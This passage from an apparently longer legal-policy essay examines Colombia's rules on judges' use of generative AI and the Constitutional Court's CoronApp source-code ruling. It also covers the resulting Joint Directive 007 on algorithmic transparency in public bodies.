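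Article 8 seems to forbid much of what the list allows. It is hard, for example, to simulate the outcome of a specific case without solving a legal problem. The Agreement also permits "analysis and assistance" in decisions on standardised, recurring legal problems, which is even harder to reconcile with the prohibition. Article 8 also bars staff from applying the law or deciding a case "exclusively" from a tool's answers, so a judge could reasonably wonder whether relying mostly on them is acceptable.

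T-323 suggests a way to read the texts together. A judge who has already reached a reasoned conclusion could use a simulation to look for counterarguments, much as the labour judge consulted ChatGPT after deciding. A judge who ran the simulation first would see the machine's answer before forming an independent view. The Agreement does not specify the order, so the clause does not contradict the ruling outright, but it permits a practice that could easily breach it. The broader criticism that the rules are ambiguous is well founded.

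The Superior Council presents the Agreement as carrying out T-323, which it cites in the preamble. It also points to workshops with specialists and judicial staff, and to advice from UNESCO. In its view, specialised tools that draw on institutional sources, under human supervision, could overcome some of the weaknesses of general chatbots. In August 2024, soon after the ruling, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024) described workshops for responsible experimentation with tools such as Copilot.

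This is a reasonable case for experimenting, but the Agreement sets stricter limits on the Council's own projects than on individual staff. Institutional tools that support judicial work must initially avoid creating content, interpreting facts or solving cases, while a judge may simulate decisions with any suitable tool available. One would expect the official, supervised tools to be allowed to do more.

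Ceballos and Giraldo say the guidelines are still being improved. The Escuela Judicial Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, the judiciary's training school, still uses T-323 and the Agreement as reference points in its AI training route. The school links this route to the Council's 2025–2026 collective agreement with staff.

### Recommendations and the cost of disclosure

Ceballos and Giraldo want the state to fix connectivity across the country and account for differences between courts when it introduces technology. The surveys also support training, since 91% of the course participants had received no formal instruction in AI beforehand, but training will achieve little in a court without internet.

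They also call for clearer criteria for use, accountability mechanisms and independent monitoring bodies with enough technical capacity. The Council's digital transformation unit now tracks how staff use AI, but it also promotes and implements AI projects. An outside monitor would have less reason to overlook failures. New uses should go through regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials with a limited number of participants, before they spread. These trials could provide evidence the study lacks, such as how many planted errors judges catch in AI summaries.

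Their final proposal is to reward disclosure by treating responsible AI use as a legitimate part of professional work. That would address the stigma the high-court assistant described, but staff would still have a reason to stay silent, because someone who admits to working faster may receive more cases.

Disclosure also takes time. When AI affects a substantive decision, the Agreement requires staff to record the tool, model, provider and date, why and how they used it, and their prompts. They must also confirm that they read and accepted the terms of use, and mark any text the tool produced. The Agreement also contains a general duty to report generative AI, so the extra work would be enormous if staff applied the rules to the fullest extent, as Ceballos and Giraldo concede. A court that adopted AI to reduce its backlog could spend much of the time it saved documenting how it used AI.

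The Agreement's wording allows a lighter approach, because it calls for the full record "especially" where AI influences substantive decisions. The Council could accept a standard one-line notice for grammar corrections and translations, and keep the detailed record for summaries of evidence, legal arguments and simulated outcomes. Litigants would then learn about the uses they are most likely to want to contest.

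## The CoronApp source code and rules for public algorithms

The rules on generative AI bind only judges and court staff. The main ruling on what the rest of the state must disclose about its software came from a dispute over CoronApp, the government's COVID-19 app. Users reported their own and their families' symptoms. With their permission, the app also sent their phone's location and used Bluetooth and wifi to trace contact with people who had tested positive. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-067/25* (2025) sets out the history of the case.

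### The request and the refusals

On 6 August 2020, Juan Carlos Upegui Mejía asked the National Digital Agency, the public body developing CoronApp, for the app's source code and the log of changes between versions. The agency refused on 14 October. It said that releasing the code could compromise users' privacy and that the app was still changing, so there was no finished product to publish. Upegui asked it to reconsider, pointing out that he had not requested anyone's data, that the agency had cited no law making the code secret, and that it could have released part of the information. On 6 November the agency confirmed its refusal, adding that the National Institute of Health held the copyright.

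Upegui brought a tutela on 11 December. He compared source code to the service protocols that public bodies already have to publish, since both set out the steps for carrying out a public function. The agency's reply was more specific than before. It admitted that the current version had weaknesses and argued that publication would let attackers exploit them. It also feared that criminals would clone the app to collect personal data. By then the app had almost 13.5 million downloads and 3.8 million active users.

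An administrative judge in Bogotá rejected the claim in January 2021. The judge found it unclear whether publication would endanger users, and concluded that such a technical matter called for the greatest possible caution. On appeal, the Administrative Tribunal of Cundinamarca consulted its own IT staff. They reported that the code contained no personal data, but that a reader might find unrepaired flaws and "perhaps" use them to reach the data. The tribunal upheld the refusal in February, also relying on copyright.

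### Upegui's case and Dejusticia's brief

Upegui co-wrote Dejusticia's study of PretorIA, but the judgment identifies him throughout as a citizen and does not support describing the lawsuit as Dejusticia's. The Court accepted his standing because he, like anyone else, holds the right of access to public information. The Foundation for Press Freedom told the Court that he was a researcher at a human-rights organisation, and the electronic file containing the tribunal's decision is named "fallo dejusticia" (Dejusticia ruling), but neither detail makes the organisation a party.

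Dejusticia's documented contribution is a brief of 29 August 2021, signed by Maryluz Barragán, Daniel Ospina Celis and Víctor Saavedra. They argued that the code was public information because it was a document, or set of documents, held by a public body. In their view, the agency had relied on a ground for secrecy that was not in the transparency law and had not shown what harm disclosure would cause.

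The Court reached much the same conclusions as Dejusticia, but so had several other organisations that submitted briefs. The judgment's footnotes on the technical questions cite Derechos Digitales, Fundación Karisma and teachers at the Politécnico Grancolombiano, a university in Bogotá. Dejusticia supported the winning side, but the judgment does not show that its brief changed the outcome.

### Why the Court ordered disclosure

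The Corte Constitucional selected the case in June 2021 because the subject was new, and ruled on 26 February 2025. It first had to decide whether source code is public information. The transparency law defines public information as anything that a body covered by the law generates, obtains, acquires or controls in that capacity. The Court found no binding rule or settled case law on source code, but noted a trend abroad towards treating it as a public document, as France has done since 2016. It reasoned that the idea of a public document must widen when the state acts through computer systems as well as on paper.

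A public body can still withhold public information if it passes the harm test in Article 28 of the law. The body has to prove all of the following:

1. Secrecy serves a legitimate constitutional and legal aim.
2. The case falls under an exception listed in Articles 18 or 19.
3. Disclosure would cause present, probable and specific harm.
4. That harm outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

The agency met only the first condition. Privacy, public health and intellectual property are legitimate aims, but the agency had not tied them to any listed exception. The Court held that this failure alone violated Upegui's right, but it still examined the arguments.

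Copyright was not a valid ground for withholding the code, because the list of exceptions protects commercial, industrial and professional secrets, which are different from copyright. The code's owner was also a public body. Public health is on the list, but it applies only where a legal or constitutional rule expressly forbids access. No rule did so for CoronApp's code, so privacy was the only remaining ground.

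The privacy argument depended on treating the program and its users' data as one thing. The data should be stored in separate, encrypted databases, so a copy of the code would not include them. If a developer left passwords or server addresses in the code, the agency can delete them before handing the code over. The Court also noted that criminals can imitate an app without its source code. The National Planning Department made a similar point about phishing, which deceives people with, for example, a copied logo or a false website. The agency itself told the Court in 2022 that it was possible to protect the data while publishing the code.

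Other institutions took the risk more seriously. The Universidad Nacional cited research from 2020 in which 84% of audited code repositories had at least one vulnerability, and it recommended giving Upegui a description of the program instead. But the figure does not show how often publishing code leads to an attack. Publication also lets outside readers report flaws for developers to fix. The Court cited a European Union study of 27 national contact-tracing apps, 25 of which were open source.

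The agency admitted that the live version had known weaknesses, and this was its best argument for secrecy. A short delay to repair them, with a fixed end date, might have been defensible. But the agency wanted to wait for a "definitive" version, and several experts told the Court that software never really reaches one. The Court objected that this wait made the secrecy open-ended. It also criticised the lower courts for resolving their technical doubts in favour of secrecy, when the law requires them to favour access.

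A separate argument concerned the Android version, which developers had built from software under the GNU General Public License. This licence lets people modify a program if they pass on the same freedoms. The agency said that less than 6% of the original code remained. The national copyright office added that the licence does not oblige anyone to publish a modified program's source code unless they release the program. That point does little to help the agency, which had released CoronApp to millions of people. The Court also ordered access to the iPhone version, which the agency had written itself, and left the copyright holder free to pursue any claim separately.

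The Ministry of Health, which had since acquired the rights, had 15 working days to hand over the code with its full history. It also had to secure users' data and tell Upegui whether any current app used an updated version. The order came very late for public oversight of the pandemic response. CoronApp had become Minsalud Digital at the end of 2021, and the ministry had withdrawn that app before the ruling. The code could still help people learn what the app had done, but they could no longer use it to correct the app while millions relied on it.

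### What the state may still keep secret

The ruling does not open all government software, because the Corte Constitucional accepts that publishing code can sometimes create disproportionate risks to national security or reveal a company's trade secrets. In those cases, a public body should look for a partial measure before refusing access altogether. It could delete the sensitive passages, have an outside auditor inspect the program, or ask the recipient to promise not to use the code commercially.

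Publishing code is also not always enough, because most people cannot read it and even an expert may be unable to predict a system's effects from the code alone. The Court therefore asks for "meaningful" transparency, which combines accessibility and explainability. Accessibility means that outsiders can audit a system and explain its effects. Explainability means that the people affected can understand, in plain language, how the system reached a particular result. For example, a family that was refused a subsidy would need to know which facts about them counted and how much.

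### What Joint Directive 007 requires

In its fourth order, the Court told the National Digital Agency, the inspector general (Procuraduría General de la Nación) and the ombudsman (Defensoría del Pueblo) to issue guidelines on algorithmic transparency within six months. They prepared a draft, and the digital-rights group Karisma commented on it in *Comentarios* (2025). The inspector general and the ombudsman issued the final version, Joint Directive 007, on 30 September 2025, with technical support from the agency.

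The directive binds everyone covered by the transparency law, including political parties and those who manage public funds. It applies to any system that uses AI and to any automated decision system, which it defines as technology that assists or replaces human judgement. That definition probably includes PretorIA. The directive also applies to apps that collect personal data, particularly location data, for proximity tracking and risk monitoring, so it covers an app like CoronApp even if nobody considers it a decision system. The definition of a decision system excludes payment systems, open-data portals and software that only stores or transmits data.

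Suppose a city uses a program to rank applicants for a housing subsidy. The city's website must give the program's name, purpose and current status, and explain what it does in the application process. It must also identify who developed the program, what kinds of data it uses and whether these include personal data. The page must list a contact for questions and another for objections, with the deadlines. The city must update the page every year, and without delay after any significant change. If the city stops using the program, it must publish the date and the reasons within three months.

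Stricter rules apply because the program helps decide who receives a benefit. The city must analyse the program's likely impact before using it and publish the main findings, including possible bias. It must also explain why it needs an automated system, which factors the program considers, where any training data came from and how a person can have a decision reviewed. The same rules cover systems that predict crime or fraud, profile people, infer emotions, diagnose illness or support people with mental illness, and systems used in services for children, ethnic minorities, migrants and other vulnerable groups. Audits after launch are optional. This is a serious gap because some kinds of discrimination become visible only once a system has processed many real cases.

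The main duty for chatbots is to tell users, before the conversation starts, that they are dealing with an automated system and what that implies. Chatbots are among the most common systems in Colombian public bodies, so many people will encounter this rule. It is also one of the easiest to check from outside, because a researcher only has to open the chat window. The rule covers chatbots that use AI or "robotic process automation", and public bodies might disagree about whether a basic scripted menu counts.

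### Where the directive is weaker than the ruling

The directive may be less helpful than the judgment behind it to someone who asks for source code today. Under the directive, public bodies decide case by case whether to release the code or give a meaningful explanation "instead", which an official could easily read as a free choice. The judgment allows a body to substitute an explanation where full publication would cause disproportionate harm, and the body has to prove that harm.

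The directive also changes the harm test by accepting harm that is "present or future", whereas Article 28 and the Court require harm that is present, probable and specific. The difference matters because the agency lost partly for relying on hypothetical future attacks. A directive cannot amend a statute, so a court should still apply the stricter test, but officials who consult only the directive when answering requests may not apply it.

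People who receive code must sign a document promising not to use it commercially or to cause harm, and not to "reproduce, distribute or present" it as their own. The last condition is harmless if it only forbids plagiarism, but a broader reading could stop a researcher from sharing the code with a colleague or quoting a faulty passage in a report. That reading would also conflict with open licences that guarantee the right to redistribute, such as the one behind CoronApp's Android version. The Corte Constitucional had suggested the milder condition that recipients inform the public body before passing the code on.

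### Who checks

Every body covered by the directive must complete an annual survey on its systems. The inspector general, the ombudsman and the National Digital Agency are to publish the results each March, including as an open data file. The inspector general and the ombudsman must also offer training and set up a group to monitor compliance. The directive allows but does not require them to support people who believe a system has violated their rights.

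A national survey could fill some of the gaps in the existing counts, which depend on what researchers can find, but it relies on public bodies to report on themselves. The Agencia de Renovación del Territorio's *Algorithmic Transparency Declaration*, for example, states that this territorial renewal agency uses no AI, algorithmic or automated decision systems. Such a clear statement is useful because others can test it. Someone still has to do so, because a body that forgot about a supplier's scoring tool could make the same declaration in good faith.

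The two supervising offices had disagreed about CoronApp. The ombudsman's office told the Court that the digital agency had violated Upegui's right to petition. The inspector general's office defended the refusal, arguing that publishing the code would make weaknesses easier to find and that congressional debates and an external audit already provided oversight. The inspector general's office now has to promote a standard that rejects much of its earlier position, so its handling of the first refusals under the directive will be an important test.

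### Dejusticia's position on regulation

In the introduction to *Digitalidad justa*, Dejusticia favours a middle course between leaving technology to the market and prohibiting it. It wants the state to use existing law, and it wants regulation to address the power of technology companies.

The CoronApp case is good evidence for relying on existing law, because Upegui won with a constitutional right and a 2014 transparency law even though Colombia had no binding national rules on the state's use of these systems. The case also shows the limits of existing law. It took four and a half years, and the Court concluded that algorithmic transparency still needed specific regulation. A general right to information does not specify when a ministry should analyse a system's impact or what it should publish on its website.

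The state owned CoronApp, so the Court never had to weigh a company's trade secrets against the public's right to know. With a privately owned system, that conflict would be central. The directive deals with it cautiously, by telling public bodies to include contract clauses that "urge" suppliers to provide the required information. A firm obligation would be better, because public bodies cannot publish information they are unable to get from their suppliers.

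Dejusticia also criticises the European Union's AI Act for lacking a human-rights focus. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and sets stricter requirements for riskier ones. One concern is that a person's protection depends on how regulators have classified the system, even though a program classed as low-risk can still wrongly refuse someone a service.

Defenders of the Act can reply that its risk tiers protect rights by putting the strictest duties where a mistake would do the most damage. The Corte Constitucional notes that public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. This is a strong answer to any claim that the Act ignores rights, but it is less convincing on accountability to the people affected, because the assessment need not be public and the Act keeps source code confidential, giving access only to a supervisory authority in certain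 cases.

Directive 007 suggests that the two approaches can work together. It sets minimum disclosure duties for every system it covers, whatever the risk, and adds stricter ones for uses especially likely to affect people's rights. An applicant for a housing subsidy therefore gets a fuller explanation than someone dealing with a less sensitive system, but both have somewhere to send an objection.

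Members of Congress have introduced AI bills many times. The *Informe nacional de Colombia*, a survey of the legal controls on algorithmic decisions by public administrations, reports that a bill filed on 28 July 2025 also takes a risk-management approach. The survey argues that current law does not authorise the state to fully automate a decision, because the relevant decree allows automation only in the internal steps before the decision. On that reading, the city may use a program to rank the subsidy applications, but an official has to make the decision. A new law could settle the question by specifying which decisions, if any, a public body may leave entirely to software. It would also need to define how much an official must do before a decision counts as human.
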